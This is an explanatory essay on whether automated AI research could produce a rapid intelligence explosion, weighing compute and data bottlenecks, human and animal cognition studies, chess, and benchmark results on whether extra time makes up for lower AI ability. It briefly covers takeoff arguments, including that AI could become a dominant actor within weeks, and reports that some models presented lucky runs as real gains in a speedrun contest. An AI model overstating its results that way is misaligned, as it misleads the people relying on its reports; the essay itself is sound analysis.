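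The 40% might also shrink. Researchers with fifty times as long to think between experiments could run smaller ones, stop failures earlier and make fewer coding mistakes. Economists would describe this as substituting labor for computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far this substitution can go, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of their model to the same data. Labor could largely replace computing power in the first version, but hardly at all in the second, which took into account that experiments on the largest models keep getting more expensive.

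Some parts of the work may also improve much less than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computation, eliminating the computation for one of them only doubles overall efficiency. Chip code that already runs at 50% of the hardware's limit can likewise become at most twice as fast. Progress might speed up sharply on the parts AI was good at, then stall until someone found a way around the rest.

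Data could be another slow step. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that much of what AI researchers know isn't written down anywhere. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, Reed thinks companies would need months of recordings and the first attempt wouldn't work. He thinks such delays could add several years to a takeoff. Davidson replies that far better learning must be possible, because a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. That proves a better method exists, but AI researchers might still take a long time to find one.

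Even without any of these limits, improvements come in rounds, because somebody has to train a new model, or at least modify an old one, before one improvement can help produce the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and compares the process to the howl when a microphone is too close to a loudspeaker. The volume rises in steps because the sound has to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone each time, which takes about a tenth of a second at a distance of 30 meters. For AI, each step might take months.

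If rounds of improvement can't be shorter than some minimum, only a limited number fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but the infinite spike in the equations disappears. Ord proves that, so long as ability keeps rising without limit, an infinite spike depends on how quickly the rounds get shorter. It can occur even if gains shrink from one round to the next. In the two-year explosion above, the tenth doubling takes 17 hours, so if each doubling needed a newly trained model, the company would have to train the model for that doubling in less than a day.

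But a minimum round length doesn't rule out a hard takeoff. If each round took a month and doubled efficiency, efficiency would rise about 4,000-fold in a year, and people would have only a few rounds to react.

Other feedback loops could weaken the bottlenecks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which automated research in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and in which higher output pays for more research. AI could then help design better chips and earn the money to buy them. Together these loops can produce explosive growth even when ideas get harder to find. But this kind of explosion would require building factories and data centers, so it would probably be slower than one that needed only better software.

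### Faster work and better ideas

In the simplest version of the standard model, a thousandfold rise in *A* gives a company a thousand times as many researchers, none cleverer than before. Ord points out that this isn't really an intelligence explosion and suggests "labour explosion" as a more accurate name. In this model, then, growth can explode even though the speed-only claim is true.

Ord treats the result as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. The difference can be large. With 40% of a project spent waiting, going from 50 times human speed to infinite speed raises the total speed-up from 2.4 to 2.5. If researchers who were 50 times as fast also chose their experiments so well that they needed only half as many, the speed-up would be

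1 / (0.2 + 0.6/50) ≈ 4.7

When experiments are the bottleneck, good judgment is worth more than any amount of extra speed.

Economists usually model better ideas as extra workers. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply the number of AI researchers by a factor that rises with that score. From older studies of how AI can trade extra training for extra thinking time, they infer that each additional point is worth 16% to 35% more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Compounded over 16 points, that makes one copy of the newer model worth 11 to 120 copies of the older one.

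Converting quality into quantity may work well for routine coding, where many weaker models can keep trying until one passes the tests. It works badly if some ideas are beyond the weaker model altogether, because then no number of copies is enough. The equations can't settle whether such ideas exist, because they assume that enough quantity can always make up for lower quality. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is over whether that assumption is true.

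*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models capability and efficiency separately. Greater capability lets AI take over research tasks it couldn't do before, while greater efficiency gets more work out of each chip on tasks it can already do. In this model, an intelligence explosion needs fast enough progress in both, and neither can make up for the other. A company with a brilliant but very expensive AI would have too few researchers, while one with millions of cheap, mediocre AIs would still need people for the hard tasks.

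### The 2026 estimates

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI development had already become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding people and chips. They multiply three quantities together:

return on research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. The return on research is the ratio of about 1 given earlier. They use 6.5 for the last quantity, so doubling the software's efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. For progress to accelerate, those 4.5 points have to roughly double the company's research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15%.

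The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic staff who answered a 2026 survey thought AI made them about four times as productive. If the gain was close to zero when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and capability has since risen by 16 points, each point has added about 9% to productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. On the other hand, 9% is an average, and recent models have probably added more per point than earlier ones did.

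The estimate's main weakness is that there is almost no direct evidence for the middle quantity. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, write that the most uncertain relationship in the model is the effect of better AI models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The result is also very sensitive to the return on research. One estimate has software efficiency tripling each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth. If the higher estimate is right and research effort has still only tripled each year, the return is about 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls from 15% to about 7% a point, below the 9% figure, so the result is an explosion instead of a fizzle, even though what AI can do hasn't changed.

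Tadepalli ran the calculation many times with parameters drawn from the plausible ranges and got an explosion in 49% of the runs. In this model, capability is probably improving fast enough for an explosion, while efficiency progress is borderline. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other parameters combined. The 49% is best read as a sign of how uncertain the outcome remains given the data, since a slightly different range for one parameter would change it a lot.

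By the calculation that gives 9%, the loop would need less than a doubling in strength to sustain itself, well short of Naam's 5 to 10 times. Much of that gap could come from different views of how useful AI is today. In a METR survey, technical workers put their own gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. If that range replaces Anthropic's fourfold figure in the same calculation, the loop has to become about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports that Naam has also argued, in a follow-up, that swarms of AI agents achieve less than many people believe, which corresponds to a low λ in the standard model.

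The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concentrate on β. According to Smith, their November 2026 article finds that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last, and concludes that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because the standard model already assumes that ideas get harder to find, and growth still explodes if extra researchers more than make up for it. Patel's case for a sudden takeoff assumes that they will. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed gives that assumption some support, but a single speed-up could also happen in a process that later slows down.

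Neither exponent would matter much if new software needed ever larger machines to run on. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly helped models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They give an extreme example in which efficiency *A* counts only up to the level of training compute *T*:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If a company stops adding chips, *T* stays fixed, and capability cannot exceed *T*². A million automated researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but the company could not benefit from them until it added more chips.

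The same economists think that an acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow abilities than in broad ones. An AI could keep getting better at making training cheaper, and so at making its successors better at the same job, because a computer can check the results. It could do this without improving at law, medicine or running a factory. It might also happen to find a way to learn from far fewer examples, and its other abilities could then improve quickly. Until it did, the acceleration would show up mainly in software and mathematics, and most people's jobs would change no faster than before.

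## Evidence from human and animal minds: speed, test scores and species differences

In most growth models, enough extra thinking can make up for lower-quality thinking. We can test this assumption on existing minds. If good reasoners differed from bad ones only in speed, the bad ones should catch up when they get more time.

### Reaction times and intelligence scores

People who react faster tend to score higher on intelligence tests. In *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, Der and Deary (2017) analyzed results from 2,196 people in the west of Scotland who were about 30, 50 or 69 years old. Participants took a 65-question reasoning test and did two reaction tasks. In one, they pressed a button whenever a zero appeared on a screen. In the other, they pressed whichever of four buttons matched the digit shown. Depending on age, reasoning scores had a correlation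 of 0.27 to 0.32 with speed on the one-button task and 0.44 to 0.53 with speed on the four-button task. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so even four-button speed accounts for only 19% to 28% of the variation in reasoning scores.

People's speeds also don't differ much. The 30-year-olds took 539 milliseconds on average to choose among four buttons, with a standard deviation of 72. Nearly all of them therefore took between about 400 and 680 milliseconds, and the quickest of these were less than twice as fast as the slowest. If thinking speeds vary by a similar factor and only speed matters, doubling the time allowed should let almost anyone match the best.

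The reasoning test had a ten-minute limit, which might explain part of the correlation, because slow workers would have lost marks just for being slow. Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023), in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, describe two earlier studies of this effect. In one, half the participants took timed tests and half took untimed ones, and the correlation between speed and scores was much the same in both groups. In the other, 367 people took both kinds, and speed correlated more strongly with the timed scores. Speed was related to untimed scores in both studies, so time limits can't be the whole explanation.

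Borter and colleagues gave 200 people a timed reasoning test and used a statistical model to remove the effect of running out of time. This reduced the correlation between reasoning and reaction speed from 0.42 to 0.32. They divided reaction speed into a basic part, which stayed the same however many buttons people had to choose from, and a part that depended on the number of choices. Basic speed had almost no correlation with reasoning (0.07), while the other part correlated at 0.48. Good reasoners apparently don't have much quicker senses or fingers, but they slow down less when there are more choices.

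Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*, go further by separating speed from efficiency. In their model, evidence for each possible answer builds up separately until one answer reaches a threshold. They call the average rate of build-up speed, and the difference between the rates for the right and wrong answers efficiency. Suppose one person gathers evidence for the right answer at a rate of 3 and for the wrong answer at a rate of 1, while another person's rates are 6 and 4. The second person is two and a half times as fast, but both are equally efficient.

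They fitted the model to data from 1,065 adults and 9,104 children who did a memory task. Efficiency accounted for about 20% of the variation in overall cognitive scores in both groups, and speed for less than 1%. The result depends on whether the model describes decisions correctly, but the model fitted the data well. The result also changes how we should read other studies of drift rate, which psychologists often call processing speed. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* finds that drift rate correlates with every other ability in its analysis. But according to Weigard and colleagues, drift rate mostly reflects how well people separate relevant from irrelevant information.

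### Trying to make people faster

Correlations can't show whether speed causes intelligence, so *Faster, but not smarter* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that tried to change people's speed directly. Each participant received nicotine through the skin in one session and a placebo in another, without anyone being told which was which. Nicotine made people quicker at checking whether an item was in a list they had memorized but had no significant effect on their intelligence scores. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the results contradict theories in which speed causes intelligence, and that some feature of brain structure may produce both speed and intelligence.

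That conclusion is too strong for the data. In a conference abstract, *Faster equals smarter?*, the same researchers report that they had only 47 participants and that the difference in test scores just missed statistical significance (p = 0.078). A large effect was never likely, either. *An Investigation of the Slope Parameters of Reaction Times and P3 Latencies* reports a correlation of 0.31 between intelligence and speed on the same kind of memory task. If speed caused all of that correlation and nicotine made people faster by half a standard deviation, their scores would rise by

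0.5 × 0.31 ≈ 0.16 standard deviations

or about two IQ points, which an experiment with 47 people could easily miss.

An earlier experiment, *Smoking and Raven IQ*, got the opposite result. Participants scored higher on Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, in a session with smoking than in one without. But people know whether they have just smoked, and nicotine may improve their attention as well as their speed. Training provides more useful evidence. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, note that people can train themselves to process information faster, but that the improvement doesn't carry over to tasks they haven't practiced.

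### Hard problems take able people longer

Schirner and colleagues also found that the link between speed and intelligence reverses on hard problems. They used data from 1,176 young adults who worked through up to 24 pattern puzzles of increasing difficulty, with no time limit. People with higher general intelligence tended to take longer over their correct answers, with a correlation of 0.50. When Schirner and colleagues compared times on each puzzle separately, high scorers were faster on the first eight puzzles and slower on the other sixteen. The pattern therefore did not arise just because the test ended after five wrong answers in a row, which meant that better solvers reached harder puzzles.

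To explain this, they built computer models of 650 of the participants' brains. In the models, more synchronized activity made decisions slower but more accurate, because more evidence accumulated before the model produced an answer. In the real participants, the link between how synchronized their brain activity was and how long they took was weak, with a correlation of only 0.13.

Another, simpler explanation for part of the result is that lucky guesses are quick. A low scorer who gets a very hard puzzle right may have picked an answer at random, while a high scorer probably worked it out. Tancoš, Chvojka and colleagues (2023), in *Faster ≠ Smarter*, avoided this problem by looking at wrong answers. They gave 514 children problems about balancing a beam, and the more able children took longer to give incorrect answers than the less able ones. Zorowitz, Chierchia and colleagues (2023), in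 *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)*, gave 1,501 adults up to 30 seconds per puzzle and also found that better solvers were slower, especially on harder puzzles.

So perhaps low scorers could do as well if they kept trying. In the most direct test of this, *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, Gonthier (2023) gave 295 students 18 of Raven's puzzles with a 10-minute limit, a 20-minute limit, or no limit. Students without a limit took 12 minutes on average, so 20 minutes was plenty. But those with 20 minutes hurried anyway, finishing in about 10, and scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than those with no limit. Students with only 10 minutes scored 0.59 lower.

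Time pressure therefore makes people reason worse. But it hurt students with good and poor working memory about equally, so those with good working memory kept roughly the same lead without a time limit. If their only advantage had been speed, removing the limit should have shrunk that lead. Even without a limit, students solved only about a third of the hardest puzzles. Likewise, *The Role of Response Times on the Measurement of Mental Ability* found that lower-ability students spent longer on difficult verbal questions than higher-ability students did, and still got fewer right.

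None of these tests is as strict as the one Finney proposed in 1997, which was to give an average person unlimited time on the hardest Mensa questions. The slowest student in Gonthier's untimed group spent half an hour on the puzzles. Somebody who spent a month might find better ways of solving them, and Deutsch would expect this of anyone motivated enough. The tests are good evidence that differences in what people can do in an hour aren't mainly differences in speed, but much weaker evidence about what people could eventually learn.

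### How much chess skill can time buy?

Chess players have ratings, so researchers can measure how much skill they lose when they have less time. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

| Rating difference | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
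| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

A rating measures only how well someone does against other players. A player rated 2,000 should score more than 99% against one rated 1,000, but the ratings don't mean that the first player is twice as good.

In blitz chess, each player has five minutes for the whole game, which leaves little time to work out long sequences of moves. Burns (2004) compared blitz tournament results with players' ordinary ratings in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ratings, a correlation of 0.9, although players had less than 5% of the normal time. So most of the difference between strong and weak players remains when they have to move almost at once. Burns takes this to mean that players recognize good moves quickly, without having to search for them.

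*The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) found that the longer players had, the more reliably the better player won, both in games on an online server and in world championship matches. If strong players simply thought faster, as a defender of the speed-only claim could argue, weaker players would find the same moves given longer, so extra time for both should help the weaker player catch up. Some of the effect may be because hurried players make more random blunders, but the results give no sign that weaker players gain more from extra time.

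Games in which only the weaker player gets extra time would be more useful evidence. Such data are rare, but the exhibitions that Garry Kasparov played as world champion against about half a dozen grandmasters at once come close. Kasparov had to divide his time among the boards, so each opponent had several times as long to think about a move. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search in Time-Constrained Expert Problem Solving* (1996) describes his play in these games as only slightly weaker than in tournaments. The difference was about 100 rating points, which would have moved him from first in the world to around tenth.

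As a rough illustration, suppose that having six times as long is always worth 100 points. A good club player rated 1,000 points below Kasparov would then need

6^10 ≈ 60 million

times as long to play as well as he did. If Kasparov took three minutes over a move, the club player would take about 345 years. The real figure could be very different, because the estimate extends results from one exceptional player to people far below that level, and extra time may be worth less the more of it a player already has.

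But anyone with 345 years would study the game instead of staring at one position the whole time, and would become a much stronger player in far less time than that. Extra time can help surprisingly little when you only apply the methods you already have, but it can help a great deal if you use it to learn better ones. A sped-up mind would have time for both, and Deutsch's argument relies on the time to learn.

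### Chimpanzees and people

Speed explains even less of the difference in intelligence between species. A chimpanzee's neurons work at about the same speed as ours, and a housefly can detect much faster flickering than we can, so faster nerves are not what lets people do physics.

Yudkowsky argues for a hard takeoff by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two species are close relatives, yet people have been to the moon and chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. The human brain is only three to four times as large, so Yudkowsky attributes most of the gap to better algorithms, or ways of using the neurons. He also argues that the improvements didn't become much harder to find as our ancestors became more intelligent. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus*, a more apelike ancestor, to *Homo erectus*.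 Yudkowsky calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", but thinks a more careful analysis leads to roughly the same conclusion.

Yudkowsky expects AI's abilities to rise much more steeply than ours did because, as he had told Hanson, an AI could use its gains to improve its own mind.

The human and chimpanzee genomes differ in only about 1% of the positions where they line up, but that comes to some 35 million single-letter differences. Most of them probably do nothing, and nobody knows how many it took to produce the human mind. Human evolution is evidence that modest changes to a brain can have enormous effects, but it took several million years, so it isn't evidence that those effects arrive quickly.

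Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds gives a different reply, arguing that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, and that making tools or passing on knowledge was only a small part of that. Simple changes that would have greatly improved those skills could therefore go unused for millions of years, and when they finally appeared, the result looked like a jump. People are also better at the tasks chimpanzees did evolve for, but not by nearly as much. AI companies, by contrast, are always looking for changes that make their systems more useful, so Christiano expects them to find the easy improvements early and AI to improve more smoothly.

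This is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat our evolution, but only if companies know what to aim for. If they train AI on tasks they can score, they may, much as evolution did, neglect an ability that is hard to score but would make everything else easier.

Culture also accounts for a lot of what makes people seem so capable. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers' brains were as good as anybody's, but they didn't know how to prepare the local food. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no writing, metal or farms, and the difference between them and us is almost entirely accumulated knowledge.

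The best-known experimental support for this view is a 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests involved physical tasks, such as keeping track of hidden food, comparing quantities or choosing a tool. The children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right on these, and the orangutans 59%. Other tests involved social tasks, such as copying a solution or understanding what someone was pointing at. The children got about 74% of these right and the apes only about a third. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children are special in their ability to learn from others, which later gives them access to all of their culture's knowledge.

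The comparison was not entirely fair to the apes. Human experimenters ran the tests, so the apes, unlike the children, had to read the intentions of another species. The children were far from the end of their development, while many of the apes were fully grown, so equal scores don't show that adult people and chimpanzees are equally good at physical reasoning.

Culture can't be the whole explanation either. In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, and after years of training she could say about four words. Culture can only help a brain that is able to absorb it, and this ability seems to depend on how the brain is built, not how fast it runs. Deutsch would agree, because he thinks the threshold lies between apes and us. So the comparison refutes the idea that all minds differ only in speed, but leaves open whether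 minds past the threshold do.

The cultural reply weakens the argument for a hard takeoff. If our ancestors took off because they became able to learn from one another, AI has already had much of that gain, since companies train it on a large share of what people have written. A second jump would have to come from something else. AIs might pass on skills by copying them directly, without years of teaching, but that would be a different advantage from the one our ancestors gained.

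### Room above the best people

If people were already near the limit of what any mind could do, only speed would be left to improve. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviews research on human experts to find out how close they are to that limit.

The research suggests that experts differ from beginners mainly in their mental representations, the ideas and patterns through which they see a situation. Beginners have to reason carefully through the options and often still do badly because they don't know which details matter. An experienced firefighter recognizes a typical garage fire and knows at once what to do. Experts are therefore fast because their representations are good, and anyone who measured only their speed would mistake a result of their skill for its cause. Good representations may also be why strong chess players lose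 so little strength in blitz.

Building good representations takes practice with clear feedback. Weather forecasters soon learn whether it rained, and they become very accurate. Stockbrokers and court judges get much poorer feedback, and Sotala cites research that puts them among the professions in which experience brings little expertise. A faster mind would have the same trouble, because it could reconsider a parole decision a million times in an afternoon but would still have to wait years to find out whether the prisoner committed another crime.

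Prediction also has limits. Small errors in a weather model grow over time, and forecasting further ahead can take exponentially more measurements and computing. Sotala quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who infers that there is a limit to how intelligent anything can be. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are close to them.

Sotala's main evidence comes from forecasting tournaments. The best participants, called superforecasters, mostly had no special expertise in the questions, such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union. They still outperformed professional intelligence analysts who could read classified reports. On a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5, superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first year and other participants 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached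 0.07, roughly the score for always giving an 81% chance to the outcome that occurred. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were 100 days ahead.

Superforecasters did this partly by breaking questions down. One of them, asked whether investigators would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains, began by working out what would have to be true for the answer to be yes, and what for it to be no. Anybody can learn to do that, so the results support Deutsch's optimism about people as well as Sotala's about AI. They show that most experts are well below the limit, but they don't show how far the limit is above the best people.

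Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction do not meaningfully constrain AI and that nothing rules out AI becoming a dominant actor within days or weeks. The first conclusion is more useful than the second. Research on experts can show that they have room to improve, but it gives almost no information about how fast a machine would improve, and failing to rule out a takeoff of a few days falls far short of showing that one is likely.

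Chess gives a clearer example of how far ability can exceed the human range. The highest rating any person has reached is 2,882, and the best programs have ratings above 3,500. The programs' ratings come mostly from games against one another, so they aren't exactly comparable with human ratings, but no grandmaster has a realistic chance in a match against them. A psychologist who had studied only human players could have measured the gap between beginners and champions precisely without learning that so much stronger play was possible.

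All the studies of reaction times and test scores have the same problem, which is that everyone in them had the same kind of brain. It runs on about 20 watts, fits inside a skull, and sends signals at no more than about 120 meters per second. The quickest people are less than twice as fast as the slowest because evolution gave them all nearly the same hardware, which AI developers don't have to use. Even if a 20% difference in speed matters little between two people, a thousandfold difference could matter enormously between a person and a machine. And the fact that some people reason better than others at the same speed doesn't prove that an AI could have ideas that no person could ever understand.

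## Controlled tests: whether extra time makes up for lower ability in AI systems

Even the slowest of Gonthier's untimed students finished within half an hour. Researchers can keep an AI model working on one problem for a thousand times longer than usual, and the model starts every run with the same abilities. So AI allows a stricter test of whether extra time makes up for lower ability.

### What a difference in speed would look like

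In *Metrics of Agent Ability*, METR (2026) describes the basic method, which is to plot each system's score against what it spends. Spending can mean money, time or tokens, the word-pieces that a model reads and writes. If an old model were just *c* times slower than a new one, its score *s* at any level of spending *x* would be

*s*_old(*x*) = *s*_new(*x*/*c*)

The old model would then need *c* times as much to reach any score, however high. The invented figures below compare that case with a model whose curve flattens.

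| Score | New model | Model ten times slower | Model that flattens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 | $10 | $2 |
| 40% | $10 | $100 | $50 |
| 60% | $100 | $1,000 | Never |
| 80% | $1,000 | $10,000 | Never |

On easy tasks, the model whose score levels off looks better than the slow one. But it can't reach 60% with any budget, so it would be a mistake to call it slow. METR sees some evidence that real generations of models differ in this way, with new models reaching scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached with any budget.

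A model's curve can also flatten because of how the test is set up. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, warn that time limits, step limits and poor handling of long histories can stop a model from using a larger budget.

And if a computer can recognize the right answer, a weak model can simply keep guessing. With a chance *p* of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

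1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if it gets 1,000 attempts. If it succeeds on average once in a billion, a million attempts give it a 0.1% chance. METR quotes results for AlphaCode, a system that writes programs. It solved almost none of its test problems at the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 retries, and over 30% with a million. The second thousandfold increase only about doubled its score.

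When answers can't be checked automatically, the model has to choose among its own guesses. According to research that METR also quotes, the usual ways of choosing, such as taking the most common answer, gain little from more guesses after the first several hundred. Extra attempts can't make up for poor judgment if the system needs that judgment to pick the right attempt.

### People and agents with equal budgets

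METR's 2024 benchmark RE-Bench compared human experts with AI agents (models that work on their own with tools) on seven AI research problems, such as making a piece of chip code run faster. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high.

If the agents had differed from people only in being faster, they would have stayed ahead at every time budget, because they would have reached the people's 32-hour results sooner. But people overtook them, so the two must have differed in something besides speed.

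METR (2026) explains the pattern with a model of apple-picking. Even if an agent achieves more than a person for $1,000, running it twice might not double the gain, because it may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement. Similarly, a fast picker who can't reach the upper branches soon strips the lower ones, leaving nothing that a second picker of the same height can reach.

METR tested newer models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Contributors, nearly all of them human, cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 and up to five days each to improve on a record from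 March 2026.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but they had only picked out lucky runs, and their gains disappeared when METR ran their programs again. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated that spending $10,000 on human work would have produced a gain of about 4%.

People did better on large budgets because they gained roughly the same amount for every extra $2,500, while the better agents gained roughly the same amount only each time their spending doubled. METR calls the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same amount the agent's *expenditure horizon*. The agent achieves more than a person only on budgets below that. The horizon depends heavily on what people's work actually costs.

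| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon | GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's setup also wasted money, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs. Better management would achieve the same gains for less money, but METR doubts it would make them much bigger. The contest's maintainer liked some of the ideas, including GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads its data, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

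As The Decoder pointed out, the next generation of models could change these results. In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect published results from 153 runs on a version of the speedrun, using 18 models and giving them up to eight days. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the rest. They chose better experiments, carried them out more carefully and interpreted noisy results better. A weaker model can't gain these abilities just by running for another week. However, none of the 18 found a fundamentally new method, so the best models may still be searching the same set of approaches, only more thoroughly.

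Agents may eventually beat people at every budget, and the expenditure horizon would then have no finite value. METR says that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions.

### Old models with very large budgets

People and agents differ in so many ways that comparing old models with new ones is a cleaner test. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. On five of the benchmarks the models could submit up to 999 answers in each attempt. The researchers then split the improvement from one generation to the next into three parts:

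- reach, the share of tasks a model can solve in at least two of five attempts;
- efficiency, how few tokens it uses on the tasks it can solve;
- reliability, how often it solves those tasks.

Efficiency is the closest of these to speed, and it improved on four of the six benchmarks in the analysis, while reach improved on all six. The improvement in reach alone doesn't refute the speed-only claim, since a faster model would also finish more tasks before the tokens ran out. Results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, are stronger evidence against it. Newer models answered more of these questions, including some that older models couldn't, but used about as many tokens per correct answer as the older models did.

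The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network that would take skilled people about 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues allowed models up to 100 million tokens to attempt it. The oldest model they tried, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, both stopped improving before they reached that limit, but Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early in the attack while Mythos Preview completed most of it. If Sonnet 4.5 were only slower, it should have kept making progress as it used more tokens.

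The results vary a lot by task and also depend on feedback. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but the study used only 12 of them and the gain differed widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests programming, nearly doubling a budget of 16 million tokens added 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they didn't.

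Extra thinking can also replace some training, as Andy Jones showed in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) with AI players of the board game Hex. Within limits, a player with a tenth of the training played as well if it had about 15 times as much computing power during the game. With a hundredth of the training, it would need 15², or 225, times as much.

Extra time makes up for a language model's lower ability only on problems the model can already nearly solve. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell and colleagues let a small model use extra computing power while answering mathematics questions. On questions where it already had some success, it could outperform a model 14 times larger that used the same total computing power. On the hardest questions, extra thinking helped little, and using the same computing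 power for a larger model worked better.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how AI companies have shifted from spending more on training models to spending more on running them. Growth models that treat one better AI as equal to many weaker ones rely on the assumption that companies can keep substituting one kind of spending for the other. The experiments suggest that they can for work the weaker AI sometimes gets right, but that the cost rises steeply on harder work.

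A model's underlying network stays fixed during a long run, whereas a person keeps learning over a long career. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, when the record of a run grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could take notes, but it couldn't practice until a skill became second nature, as a club player with 345 years to study chess would. So the flat curves show what a mind gains from more time with the methods it has, but they are much weaker evidence about a mind that learns as it works. Deutsch could accept all these results, because he thinks today's models are below the threshold where his argument applies.

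### Time horizons measure human work

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the best-known way of comparing models with people. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, tested AI on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. If *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of tasks that are a quarter as long as *h*.

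A horizon of 14 hours therefore means that the work would take a person 14 hours. The AI might do it in 20 minutes or in two days. Running the same model on chips ten times as fast wouldn't change its horizon, as long as the test limits tokens instead of hours. A rising horizon doesn't mean that AI is getting faster, or that it can run unattended for the length of its horizon.

The horizon depends on how many tokens the model may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which uses the stricter standard of 80% success, reports that raising the limit on cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. A recent but weaker model went from 40 minutes to 4 hours. With the higher limit, it did better than the best models had with the lower one, so extra time can make up for lower ability. But the best models gained even more,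 and their lead over the weaker model grew from about 80 minutes to 10 hours.

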